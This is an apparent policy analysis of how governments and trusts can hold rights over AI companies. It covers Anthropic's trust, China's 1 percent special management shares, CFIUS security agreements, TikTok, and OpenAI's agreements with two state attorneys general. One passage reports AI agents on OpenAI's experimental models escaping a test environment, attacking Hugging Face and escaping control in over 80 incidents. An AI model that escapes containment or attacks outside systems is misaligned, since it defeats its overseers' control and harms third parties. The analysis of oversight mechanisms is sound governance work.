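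If that reading is right, the trust protects Anthropic from its outside investors better than it protects the public from Anthropic. The founders and employees train the models and decide when to release them. The trust may become more important when most of the founders have left and their share disappears. The board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). This will make it harder for investors to replace the directors quickly.

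There is no public example of the trust or its directors stopping, delaying or changing a model release. They may have done so privately, or executives may have held something back because they expected an objection. But thezvi thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and its choice of directors somewhat supports that view. In October 2026 the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official (The Standard). Narasimhan has run a company whose products must pass safety trials before sale, which is useful experience, but neither man has a background in AI research.

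The trust hasn't yet faced a public test of whether it would remove a chief executive. After OpenAI's board fired and then reinstated Sam Altman in 2023, worried investors asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. But a trust meant to put safety first has to be willing to cause such a crisis if the reasons are good enough.

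The arrangement did not stop Anthropic from raising money. The company warned in its filing that its governance could lead to decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests (The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*). Investors paid $83 a share, more than the $70 to $78 the company first suggested (The Tech Portal). They may accept the risk that the trust will cost them money, or doubt that it ever will. They might be more nervous about a government with the same right, because it could have political reasons to use it.

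### When appointments make a company part of the state

If a government appoints enough of a company's directors, the company may have to obey the constitutional rules that bind the government. The leading American case is *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1995. Michael Lebron, an artist, sued Amtrak, the passenger railway, for refusing to display his political advertisement on a billboard in New York's Penn Station. He sued under the First Amendment, which protects free speech against the government but not against private companies.

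Congress had declared by statute that Amtrak was not part of the government. The Court held that this determined Amtrak's status under laws that Congress could change, but not under the Constitution. The president appointed six of Amtrak's nine directors, and the government also controlled the choice of the other three. The Court ruled that a company is part of the government for First Amendment purposes if the government creates it by special law, to further governmental objectives, and keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. Lebron won on that point but lost the case when an appeals court found that Amtrak's refusal was lawful.

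One government director, or even three out of nine, would not meet this test. A permanent government majority on the board of OpenAI or Anthropic probably wouldn't either, since private founders set up both companies under ordinary Delaware law. The answer would be less certain if Congress passed a law that rebuilt an AI company around public goals and gave the government most of its board seats. The Sanders bill comes fairly close, although the government would start with exactly half the seats.

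An AI company that became part of the state could face lawsuits whenever its model refused to write something lawful or the company closed a user's account. Courts would probably let it withhold instructions for making a weapon, but it might have to defend many of its other restrictions one by one. The government can also become responsible for a single decision that it forces a private company to make, so a government-appointed director who threatened the board with official retaliation could create a constitutional problem even if the government had not appointed a majority of the board.

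Temporary government control is less likely to make a company part of the government. In 2017 a federal appeals court held in *Herron v. Fannie Mae* that Fannie Mae had not become part of the government, even though a federal agency had controlled it since 2008, because that control was not permanent. The same reasoning would help an AI company whose government directors gained a majority only after a trigger and lost it on a fixed date.

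## China's 1 percent shares in technology companies

China's special management shares combine a board seat with a veto. A state-linked fund buys about 1 percent of a technology company's operating subsidiary, names one of its directors, and gains a say over content or senior appointments. Officials have used these shares mainly at companies that carry news, video and social media. State funds have since also bought into Chinese AI developers, but apparently without the same rights.

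### What the state gets for 1 percent

The shares first appeared in 2013. Business Insider India, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes them as a way for the government to loosen its control of business without giving companies full autonomy. Since 2015 they have been a common way to influence private news and content companies, according to a Financial Times investigation that the NZ Herald republished in January 2023. In 2016 China's media regulator advised state groups buying the shares to ask for at least 1 percent, a board seat and the right to review content.

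The terms at ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin, are the best documented. On April 30, 2021, WangTouZhongWen, a company owned by three state entities, acquired 1 percent of a subsidiary, Beijing ByteDance Technology. One of the three entities had links to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. WangTouZhongWen paid 2 million yuan, or about $309,000, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. The subsidiary was then raising its registered capital, the sum its owners commit to pay in, to 200 million yuan, so the state paid 1 percent of the registered capital and apparently nothing extra for the value of the business.

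In return, WangTouZhongWen could nominate one of the subsidiary's three directors. It chose Wu Shugang, a Communist Party official who had run the CAC division that supervises online commentary. The company documents seen by the Financial Times give him a vote on strategy, investment plans, mergers, profit distribution, and the choice and pay of the top three executives. The other two directors can outvote him on some of these matters.

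They can't outvote Wu on the editor-in-chief, who is in charge of censorship, because the bylaws require Wu's approval to appoint or dismiss one. The Financial Times calls this a right to appoint the chief censor, but the clause it quotes gives him a veto, so someone else would still have to propose a candidate. Wu can also chair the subsidiary's "content safety committee" or choose its chair, and he can call a board meeting whenever he wants.

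Less is known about two purchases at the e-commerce company Alibaba. In September 2022, a vehicle of the state-owned Zhejiang Media Group bought 1 percent of a unit of Youku, Alibaba's video service, and put one of its managers on the board (Sawt Beirut). A few months later, a fund vehicle backed by the CAC and several state firms bought 1 percent of another unit, Guangzhou Lujiao. The South China Morning Post's *China’s government to take ‘golden shares’ in Alibaba, Tencent* dates the second purchase to January 4, 2023, but the Inquirer's *China acquires 'golden shares' in two Alibaba units* dates it to December 2022. Lujiao's new director has the same name as a CAC official. Two people involved told the Financial Times that the CAC wanted tighter control over content on Youku and Alibaba's web browser.

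| Subsidiary | State-linked holder | Purchase | Known rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weimeng (part of Weibo, a social media company) | WangTouTongDa | April 2020, 10.7 million yuan | One of three directors; vetoes over some content decisions and some financing |
| Beijing ByteDance Technology | WangTouZhongWen | April 2021, 2 million yuan | One of three directors; approval of the editor-in-chief; choice of chair for the content safety committee |
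| Main Chinese company of Kuaishou, a video app | Beijing Radio and Television Station | 2022, price undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Youku Film and Television (Alibaba) | Vehicle of Zhejiang Media Group | September 2022, price undisclosed | A director; other rights undisclosed |
| Guangzhou Lujiao (Alibaba) | WangTouSuiCheng | December 2022 or January 2023, price undisclosed | Apparently a director; other rights undisclosed |

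In January 2023, officials were also discussing a stake in a subsidiary of Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat. Sayari (2026), a company that sells corporate data, warns that such shares can give the state influence over major investments as well as content. The ByteDance charter supports this, but other 1 percent stakes may not carry the same rights.

### Why the share sits with the licences

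China restricts foreign ownership of companies that provide internet content. Weibo, whose shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, therefore uses a variable interest entity, a structure in which contracts replace ownership. Weibo's *Form 20-F*, its annual report for 2025, describes the structure.

Foreign investors buy shares in Weibo Corporation, a Cayman Islands holding company that owns a Chinese subsidiary, Weibo Technology. Another company, Weimeng, holds the internet licences. Four employees of Weibo or its parent own 99 percent of Weimeng, and Weibo Technology owns no shares in it. The employees have signed their votes over to Weibo Technology, pledged their shares to it, and given it an option to buy them out when the law allows. Weimeng also pays Weibo Technology almost all of its economic benefit in fees.

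The state-linked fund owns the remaining 1 percent of Weimeng and is not a party to these contracts, so Weibo can't vote the fund's shares, take them as security or force the fund to sell. Weibo says it still controls Weimeng.

Holding a share in the licensed subsidiary is cheap and effective for the government. A 1 percent stake in the Cayman company would cost far more and would normally bring no special rights. A director at Weimeng sits on the board of the company that needs the state's permission to operate. Weimeng and a sister company, together with their subsidiaries, bring in about 86 percent of Weibo's revenue.

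The fund has little to gain financially. Its purchase price valued Weimeng at about 1.07 billion yuan, or roughly $150 million. Yet in 2025 alone, Weimeng and the sister company owed Weibo Technology about $652 million in service fees. Since most of the money leaves Weimeng this way, a 1 percent stake in it is worth much less than 1 percent of Weibo's business. In this respect, the special management share resembles a golden share with no economic value.

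When the state buys into the subsidiary, foreign investors keep the same percentage of the Cayman company but have less control over the business that earns the money. Their legal position there is also weaker than the fund's, because the fund owns registered shares in Weimeng while they depend on contracts that, Weibo warns, no court has tested and the government could disallow. Weibo might also need the fund's consent for some of Weimeng's future financing.

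The government's share is in a Beijing subsidiary, which also limits what it covers. TechNode (2021) reports that the ByteDance deal gave the government no stake in TikTok. ByteDance says the subsidiary holds the licences for Douyin and the news app Toutiao and has no input into the company's global operations. The company later removed "ByteDance" from the subsidiary's name to distance Wu from its products abroad. These steps restrict his formal powers, but an official could still raise a concern about TikTok with executives he already meets.

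### How far a director can reach

In *China's golden tech grab* (Oman Observer, 2022), law professor Angela Huyue Zhang sets out the case for the shares. A government director hears about a company's plans early and can stop them, so the government doesn't have to punish the company afterwards. Her example is the ride-hailing company Didi, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) advised to complete a cybersecurity review before listing in New York. Didi listed anyway in June 2021, raising $4.4 billion, and the CAC announced an investigation within days. Didi eventually left the exchange. Zhang thinks a government director with a golden share might have vetoed the listing.

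A parent company normally decides whether to list its own shares, so a government-appointed director at a Chinese subsidiary would have had no vote on the parent's listing. The government could have vetoed the listing only if it held that right at the parent, or if the subsidiary's charter somehow covered the parent's listing.

Zhang also doubts that the shares are of much use to regulators. A director can veto only what comes to the board, and Chinese regulators mostly object to everyday conduct, such as how a company handles user data or treats its workers. Weibo is an example. A CAC-backed fund had held a seat on Weimeng's board since 2020, but the CAC still fined Weibo 44 times between January and November 2021, a total of just over $2 million. In December it fined Weibo again and publicly reprimanded it for its content moderation, and the share price fell by almost 10 percent that day.

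Those fines suggest that the director did not control daily moderation, despite having vetoes over some content decisions. A platform makes too many decisions about individual posts for a board to review. ByteDance's terms deal with this problem better by giving the state's director a veto over who is in charge of moderation.

### Evidence on what changed afterwards

No published study appears to isolate the effect of the 1 percent shares on content removal, investment or share prices. Such a study would be difficult because only a few companies have disclosed their terms, and most of the known purchases took place between 2020 and early 2023, when the government was also fining and investigating technology companies. If a platform removed more posts after selling a share, the cause might have been the new director, or the platform might have just seen the government act against Didi.

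*Political Party and Firm Value, Evidence from Control Shift in SOEs* (2025) examines a reform that moved control over boards or corporate decisions at state-owned companies from government agencies to the Communist Party. It uses an event study, which compares a company's share price around an announcement with the price expected from the wider market. State-owned companies listed in mainland China and Hong Kong suffered significant losses, so investors evidently disliked the additional party control. This is only a partial comparison for 1 percent shares, because these companies already belonged to the state and the reform changed control over the whole company. The study doesn't measure how much a private company loses when it gives a fund one director and a few vetoes at a subsidiary.

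*Financing Entrepreneurship and Innovation in China* (2021) finds that backing from fund managers wholly owned by the government seems to reduce a start-up's chances of success. Government-backed venture funds also earn lower returns. This may be because officials interfere in the start-ups or choose weaker ones, perhaps to support a favoured region or industry. These findings are therefore weak evidence about special rights, which the state usually acquires in companies that have already succeeded.

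### Other ways to control the same companies

The government can influence a platform without owning any of it. Under the Cyber Security Law, as Weibo describes it, the authorities can fine a company that fails to remove prohibited content, by up to 10 million yuan in the worst cases, and can close its website or revoke its licences. Chinese company law also lets party members set up a party organisation inside a private company and requires the company to support its work. The Asia Business Daily's *China Directly Intervenes in Internet Companies' Management* reports that the CAC regularly sends officials to large internet companies.

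These powers would probably have made ByteDance remove banned posts even if Wu hadn't joined the board. Oster and Osawa report that the government had spent years increasing its influence over the management of online media before the crackdown. The share more likely adds to the government's influence over matters that content law doesn't cover, such as mergers, investment plans and executives' pay. It also gives an official regular access to board discussions and lets him reject an editor-in-chief without issuing an order that outsiders might see.

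### Control, or a sign of favour

Some investors saw the shares as good news. The government bought into Alibaba's units while it was easing its two-year crackdown on technology companies, as Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* points out. A company with a state shareholder might expect fewer surprises, since officials would already know its plans and could settle disagreements in private. From 2016 officials had also discussed giving online media companies licences to expand in return for shares, so a company could reasonably see giving up a share as a condition of growth.

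Weibo's fines are strong evidence against relying on this protection, particularly because the regulator that backed the fund imposed them. A CAC-backed fund also invested in Full Truck Alliance, a truck-hailing company, though apparently not through a golden share. The CAC still opened a surprise cybersecurity review of the company two weeks after it listed in New York. Zhang adds that Chinese agencies compete with one another, so a share held by one may do little to restrain the others.

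The companies seem to have seen the shares as a real means of control and not just a symbol, since they cared which state body would hold them. Tencent wanted a government entity from its home city, Shenzhen, instead of the Beijing fund that had bought into ByteDance, and executives at the streaming service Bilibili were pushing for a state holder from Shanghai. They may have expected a local government, which benefits from their jobs and taxes, to be easier to work with than the national regulator.

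ByteDance's terms give the state control over a few important decisions. Whether the company gets favourable treatment in return is much less certain, because no published contract obliges a regulator to provide it. How often state directors use their vetoes is unknown. No public record shows Wu rejecting an editor-in-chief, but executives would probably ask his view before proposing one.

### State money in AI developers

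The Chinese state already holds special management shares within ByteDance and Alibaba, which both develop AI models. But the known shares are in units that run news, video and browser businesses, and none of the published terms mentions AI models.

State investment in Chinese AI has grown quickly. The data firm PitchBook counted fewer than 10 AI deals a year with government-linked investors before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, according to *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026), which cites Fortune. *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes a debate in China over how state funds should balance risk and innovation. Most of this money seems to be ordinary investment. The CAC-backed fund that bought into ByteDance had invested in more than 40 technology companies by May 2022, including the AI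 company SenseTime, but Zhang writes that most of these investments do not appear to be golden shares.

DeepSeek, China's best-known model developer, took outside money for the first time in June 2026, raising more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion (Li, 2026, *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*). Tencent and the other commercial investors invested through a partnership controlled by the founder, Liang Wenfeng. They received no votes and can't sell for five years. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, reportedly invested in DeepSeek directly, with voting rights and no restriction on selling. Reuters could not confirm these terms, according to stol.it's *DeepSeek sammelt bei erster Finanzierungsrunde Milliarden ein*.

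The reported terms of DeepSeek's funding round don't fully support the conclusion of CIW News' *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* that the state now has direct influence over the company's model plans, licensing and foreign deals. CIW News puts the state fund's investment at about 1 billion yuan, which at the round's valuation would buy roughly a quarter of 1 percent of DeepSeek. Liang controlled about 84 percent before the round, and he also controls the partnership that holds the commercial investors' money. That leaves him well above the two-thirds majority that Chinese company law requires to change a charter. The fund can't block anything without a veto, and no report mentions one. CIW News also refers to a state "seat", but its account of the terms covers only votes and the right to sell.

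*How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) likewise presents the deal as strengthening Liang's position. The fund may still have influence, for the same reasons that a platform listens to the CAC, but that influence would not come from its quarter of 1 percent of the votes.

Less is known about the state's rights at other developers. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and its competitor StepFun have each raised hundreds of millions of dollars from a mix of state-backed and private Chinese investors. No public report shows a special management share at either company, or at Zhipu, which is listed in Hong Kong. All three may have unpublished contracts with investors.

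The government has a more direct way to influence who finances these companies. In April 2026 it reportedly began requiring strategic AI companies to get approval before accepting American investment. This works like a veto over financing and doesn't require the state to own a share.

### Political content and model safety

There is no documented case of a special management share being used to delay a dangerous model, restrict one after an incident or secure its weights. The known rights attached to these shares cover political and other prohibited content, appointments and corporate finance. ByteDance's "content safety committee" deals with what users may see on the company's platforms. Its name can mislead because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security.

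The ByteDance terms could be adapted to model safety. A charter could require a government director's approval to appoint or dismiss the head of safety, and let that director choose the chair of the committee that reviews releases. Unlike the US Steel veto, this would not require an official to approve each decision, so it could influence internal use and security as well as releases. It would work only if the head of safety had the authority to stop a project. If executives could overrule the safety staff, the government's veto would cover only the appointment and dismissal of an adviser.

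A government that can veto candidates for head of safety could also use that right for censorship, because the head of safety decides, among other things, which questions a chatbot refuses. The government could insist on someone who will stop a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent, and then expect that person to stop it from discussing a protest.

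## Government rights that need no shares

China's government buys 1 percent of a company to get a board seat and a veto. A government can get similar rights without buying shares by making them a condition of an approval the company needs. The United States has done this for decades with foreign-owned defence contractors and foreign takeovers. In 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the two states' chief legal officers, did something similar with OpenAI.

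### Defence contractors with foreign owners

A US company needs a facility clearance to work on classified contracts. If a foreign owner controls the company, the government withholds the clearance until the company agrees to limit what the owner can see and do. Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out the options, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) supervises most of the resulting arrangements.

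Under a special security agreement, the foreign parent may keep its own representatives on the board, but outside directors must outnumber them. The outside directors are US citizens with security clearances and no earlier ties to the company or its parent. The parent chooses them and the company pays them, but DCSA must approve each one. The outside directors and the board's cleared executives form a permanent Government Security Committee, which keeps classified and export-controlled information away from the parent. The committee sends DCSA an annual compliance report and meets with the agency to review it.

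BAE Systems' American subsidiary operates under one of these agreements, and Britain has a golden share in the parent company. Two governments therefore hold special rights in the same group, and the United States got its rights without a share.

Under a proxy agreement, the foreign parent hands its votes to a few cleared US citizens, normally three, whom DCSA has approved. They sit on the board and exercise nearly all the powers of an owner. The parent still receives the profits, but it has a say only on a few matters, such as a merger, the sale of the business or a bankruptcy filing.

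Under either agreement, the approved directors' special duty is to protect government secrets. The agreement would give them no particular reason to object if an American agency ordered something dangerous, as long as the contractor guarded the plans properly.

A similar committee could help an AI company secure its model weights, since that also means keeping valuable information from unauthorized people. Unlike the holder of a veto, the committee can order work and check that staff have done it. It would need different powers to oversee model releases.

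If a contractor breaks its agreement, DCSA can invalidate its clearance, which stops it from winning new classified work, or revoke the clearance. Either penalty could ruin a company that sells mainly to the Pentagon, but an AI developer that earns most of its money from businesses and consumers could give up its classified contracts and stay in business.

The annual review also depends on how well the reviewer does its job. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the Defense Department could not ensure that its oversight of foreign-influenced contractors was sufficient. Among other things, it found that the department did not systematically collect and analyse information on contractors' foreign business dealings.

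### Agreements that let a foreign investment proceed

A national security agreement covers a wider range of risks. CFIUS, the committee that reviewed the US Steel purchase, negotiates one when it thinks conditions can make a foreign investment safe enough to approve. A typical agreement might restrict who can access certain data, require a security officer, and put a security director on the board. The company usually nominates the director, and the agencies that monitor the agreement can reject the nominee. An agreement may also require the company to pay for an outside monitor or auditor who reports to the government.

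CFIUS can fine a company that breaks its agreement. Since December 2024 the maximum fine has been at least $5 million, and it can be as high as the value of the transaction. CFIUS can also reopen its review of the investment if the breach is serious enough.

T-Mobile US, whose largest shareholder is Germany's Deutsche Telekom, signed a national security agreement in 2018 so it could merge with its competitor Sprint. In August 2024 CFIUS disclosed that it had fined the company $60 million, the largest penalty CFIUS had imposed up to then. It found that in 2020 and 2021 T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and had not reported some of the incidents promptly, which delayed the government's investigation. T-Mobile blamed technical problems during the merger. It said they affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests and that the data never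 left the law enforcement community.

The fine equaled about seven hours of T-Mobile's 2023 revenue. Naming the company publicly may have hurt it more, since CFIUS had rarely done that. The penalty came three years after the last violation. An AI incident could be over in days, so a fine that late could only deter later incidents.

In another case from 2024, CFIUS fined an unnamed company $8.5 million. The majority shareholders had removed all the independent directors, which left the security director's seat empty and the board's security committee defunct. A security director usually holds office under ordinary company law, so shareholders can vote the director out and pay the fine. A golden share with its own appointment right prevents this because only its holder can remove the director.

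CFIUS can impose these conditions only when it reviews an investment. Besides takeovers, it can review a small foreign stake in a company with critical technology, but only if the investor gets a board seat, access to technical secrets or a role in important decisions. The "purely financial" investments that Amodei wanted from the Gulf would probably fall outside its powers. If a developer keeps its foreign investors passive, it avoids their influence, but CFIUS also cannot require it to appoint a security director.

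### TikTok

The TikTok case tested how far such an agreement can go. CFIUS was already investigating ByteDance's 2017 purchase of Musical.ly, an app ByteDance had merged into TikTok, when President Trump ordered the company in August 2020 to sell its American business. ByteDance went to court and kept negotiating. By August 2022 it had offered the government a detailed draft agreement.

The draft put Americans' data and the systems that handled it in a new subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security. Oracle, an American cloud company, would store the data and inspect the source code. The government would approve the subsidiary's security directors and could suspend TikTok in the United States if the company broke certain promises. On paper, these rights were stronger than a small shareholder could expect.

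The Biden administration still rejected the draft because it didn't trust ByteDance to comply and doubted that anyone could catch a violation. In court, the government said that TikTok's source code had about two billion lines and that Oracle had estimated it would need three years to review them. Congress passed a law in April 2024 to ban the app unless ByteDance gave up control, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

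Even then, the threat worked slowly. Trump postponed enforcement several times, so TikTok stayed available for another year despite a law meant to remove it. He evidently did not want to shut down an app with 170 million American users. A government might be equally reluctant to suspend an AI model that many businesses depend on.

In January 2026 TikTok's American business moved into a joint venture. Oracle and the private equity firm Silver Lake each took 15 percent, as did MGX, the Abu Dhabi state investment vehicle that also invests in OpenAI and Anthropic. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the 20 percent limit in the law. The venture is responsible for American users' data, content moderation and the security of the recommendation algorithm, which it licenses from ByteDance. ByteDance's own companies kept advertising and e-commerce.

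Most of the venture's seven directors are American, and none was a government official when the venture was announced. The US government changed the owners and left the new board to them. Oracle still has to check the software, so the verification problem that caused the 2022 draft to fail remains, though it is smaller.

### OpenAI's agreements with two states

OpenAI needed no clearance or foreign investment approval to restructure, but a charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned it. The foundation is incorporated in Delaware and has assets in California, and both states supervise charities. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

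OpenAI originally proposed removing its business from the nonprofit's control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, and she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed the company to change the plan. A year later they agreed not to object to a version that kept the nonprofit in control. Jennings published her conditions in a statement, and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General's Office (2025).

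The foundation holds a special class of stock, Class N, in OpenAI's operating company. As long as it does, only the foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval for six kinds of action, which include selling the business, changing its stated mission and issuing other stock that can vote for directors, but do not include releasing a model.

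The foundation's Safety and Security Committee is responsible for decisions about releases. Under the memorandum, the committee was to receive a contract with the operating company giving it "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. The committee can also require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. This avoids a weakness of the draft golden share, which depended on the company's own ratings.

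The committee's power over training is less clear. Halting a release is the strongest measure either document names, so OpenAI could argue that the committee cannot stop a training run. The committee could reply that its approval right also covers development, and that unsafe training is plainly a safety matter. The contract may settle this, but OpenAI has published neither the contract nor its definition of "safety and security", as Not For Private Gain points out.

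Neither state got a director or a veto of its own. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board and may attend the operating company's board meetings, where he must receive all the information the company's directors regularly get. But he does not represent the states. If California thought a model was too dangerous to release, Bonta could urge the committee to stop it, and would have to go to court if the committee refused. A judge might well defer to a committee that had studied the evidence and decided in good faith.

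California did get regular meetings. Senior people from the company must be available to Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a foundation committee twice a year. The foundation must also give the office 21 days' notice before it consents to any of these changes:

- a change of control of the operating company
- a change to the company's mission
- a charter amendment that removes or materially reduces the foundation's special rights
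- moving either headquarters out of California.

The 21 days start only when Bonta's office has received all the material facts. The office can hire experts to review the change and charge the reasonable cost to the foundation. These terms avoid the incomplete information and lack of money that often weaken government reviews, but they apply only to the four changes in the list. OpenAI must also notify the office before it materially changes the safety committee's authority, but the memorandum does not require notice of a new model, a test result or an incident.

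Any dispute about the memorandum goes to San Francisco's Superior Court. The document sets no penalty for a breach, so the state would have to ask the court for an order. It has no end date, and neither side can end it alone. The foundation could still give up its Class N stock, and the appointment and approval rights that come with the stock would lapse. California would probably get its 21 days' notice, because giving up the stock would amount to a change of control.

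### The safety committee's record

The committee has delayed models. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay". He also said that its requests for more information had held up other models and that it had met no pushback.

This is better evidence than anything published about Anthropic's trust. It also weakens a complaint by Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the company. But Kolter did not explain what the delays were for or how long they lasted. The lack of pushback could mean executives respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they could easily accept.

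In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Not For Private Gain, on June 27 OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. A power to halt releases would not have affected these decisions, because they were about using a model internally.

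Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know whether the committee heard about the earlier warning signs. The company said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation. In August OpenAI paused some training and testing and announced new safeguards, after an early assessment that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. Not For Private Gain describes these as the company's decisions and mentions no order from the committee, though the committee may have pressed for them in private. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28, and the committee's part in that decision is also unclear.

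Its members have other jobs, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no sign that the foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The foundation's board is also not very independent of the company's. Kolter was the only member of the foundation's board who did not also sit on the company's, although OpenAI had until late October to name another. The two directors OpenAI added in July joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. Because the boards have almost the same members, using the foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors would mean asking them to dismiss themselves.

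### What California did after the attack

Bonta's office opened an investigation into the attack and served a subpoena at the end of September, citing a broader inquiry into OpenAI's security incidents (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)). On November 16, the office sued the operating company and the foundation that is supposed to supervise it.

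The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which apply even to companies that have never signed an agreement with the attorney general. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. He also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI has told investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing. If a court counted each incident as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total little more than $400,000. Counting each person misled could produce a far higher total, but the order to change practices is the part of the suit that could affect safety.

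California's account of its investigation raises doubts about the meetings it negotiated in 2025. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" its investigation and answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents. If the allegations are true, even subpoenas did not get California much of what it needed, so more than a year of scheduled meetings would not have either.

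OpenAI disputes this account. A spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made a transparent effort to understand the problem and would keep sharing information with Bonta's office. The spokesperson also said the lawsuit singled OpenAI out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

The agreement may have helped in ways that outsiders can't see. Bonta said in September that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a POLITICO report. His office already meets OpenAI's executives every quarter, so it knows whom to contact. But Pennsylvania negotiated no such agreement and still joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers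 from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

### How the arrangements compare

| | Foreign-owned defence contractors | National security agreements | OpenAI's agreements with the states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Keeping classified and export-controlled information from the owner | Risks that the foreign investment creates | The foundation's control, the mission, and safety decisions |
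| Government's role on the board | Approves outside directors or proxy holders | Often approves a security director | None; the foundation appoints directors |
| Information | Annual report and review | Company reports, often with an outside monitor or auditor | Regular meetings with California; notice of governance changes |
| Sanction | Loss of clearance | Fines, or a new review of the investment | A court order |
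| Duration | While the foreign control and the clearance last | Until CFIUS ends or changes it | No end date, but some rights last only while the foundation keeps its stock |

All three give a government more influence than a small shareholding like the US stake in Intel does. A security agreement can give the government a say over who sits on the board, require regular reports and penalize the company for breaking its promises. The company can't dilute these rights by issuing more shares. The government also has no investment whose value would fall if it enforced the agreement.

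The OpenAI agreements give the most power over decisions about models, but the states depend on the foundation to use it. The defence agreements cover a much narrower subject, but DCSA chooses whom to trust and can punish the company directly. An AI safety agreement could combine the two. It would give a committee of outside directors, approved by a government agency, the power to halt releases, as in the OpenAI agreements, and a paid monitor would report to that agency. The agreement should state expressly that the committee can stop training and internal use, and should require the company to report serious incidents within days.

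The government would still need something to offer in return for these rights. A company can refuse to grant them if it wants no classified work, sells no influential stake to foreigners and has no charity among its owners. Anthropic, for instance, has never belonged to a charity, so the attorneys general had no such restructuring to approve and no similar opportunity to demand a safety committee. Congress could make companies need approval by requiring a licence to train or release the most capable models, but it could then write the safety conditions into the licence and might not need rights on the board.

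A government also loses some bargaining power once it has given its approval. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 organisations asked Bonta to revisit the OpenAI deal because of new evidence from Musk's trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). He can't cancel the memorandum without OpenAI's consent. But he made his approval conditional on the accuracy of the company's statements to him, so a serious falsehood might let him reopen the matter in court. OpenAI's planned stock market listing could give him a better opportunity. If the listing requires a change to the foundation's special rights, the foundation must give his office 21 days' notice, and he could ask for the incident reports that the first agreement left out.

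## Whether these rights reach safety-critical decisions

A government's right over an AI company can change a safety-critical decision only if four conditions hold:

- The right covers the decision.
- Its holder learns of the decision while there is still time to change it.
- The holder can judge the technical evidence, or has somebody independent who can.
- The company can't avoid the right by calling the activity something else or moving it to where the right doesn't apply.

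A right that usually meets each condition can still fail often, because it has to meet all of them. Suppose a veto covers a decision, and each of the other three conditions holds in 80 percent of the cases where the earlier ones hold. The veto then works in about 51 percent of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

### Which decisions each right covers

The table below shows only which decisions each right covers. "Block" means the holder can stop the company from doing something, and "order" means the holder can make it act. "One vote" means the holder's director can vote if the decision comes to the board, which it often won't.

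| Right | Train | Use internally | Release | Restrict after an incident | Secure weights | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority stake on Intel's terms | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Golden share on British terms | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Golden share with a veto on risky releases | No | No | Block | No | No | No |
| The same share, extended to internal use and a schedule of security work | No | Block, except for tests | Block | No | Block cuts to the agreed work | No |
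| One appointed director | One vote | One vote | One vote | One vote | One vote | One vote |
| Half the board seats, as the Sanders bill might give | Block, if the board decides | Block, if the board decides | Block, if the board decides | No | No | No |
| Board majority after a trigger | Order | Order | Order | Order | Order | Order |
| Special management share on ByteDance's terms | No | No | No | No | No | No |
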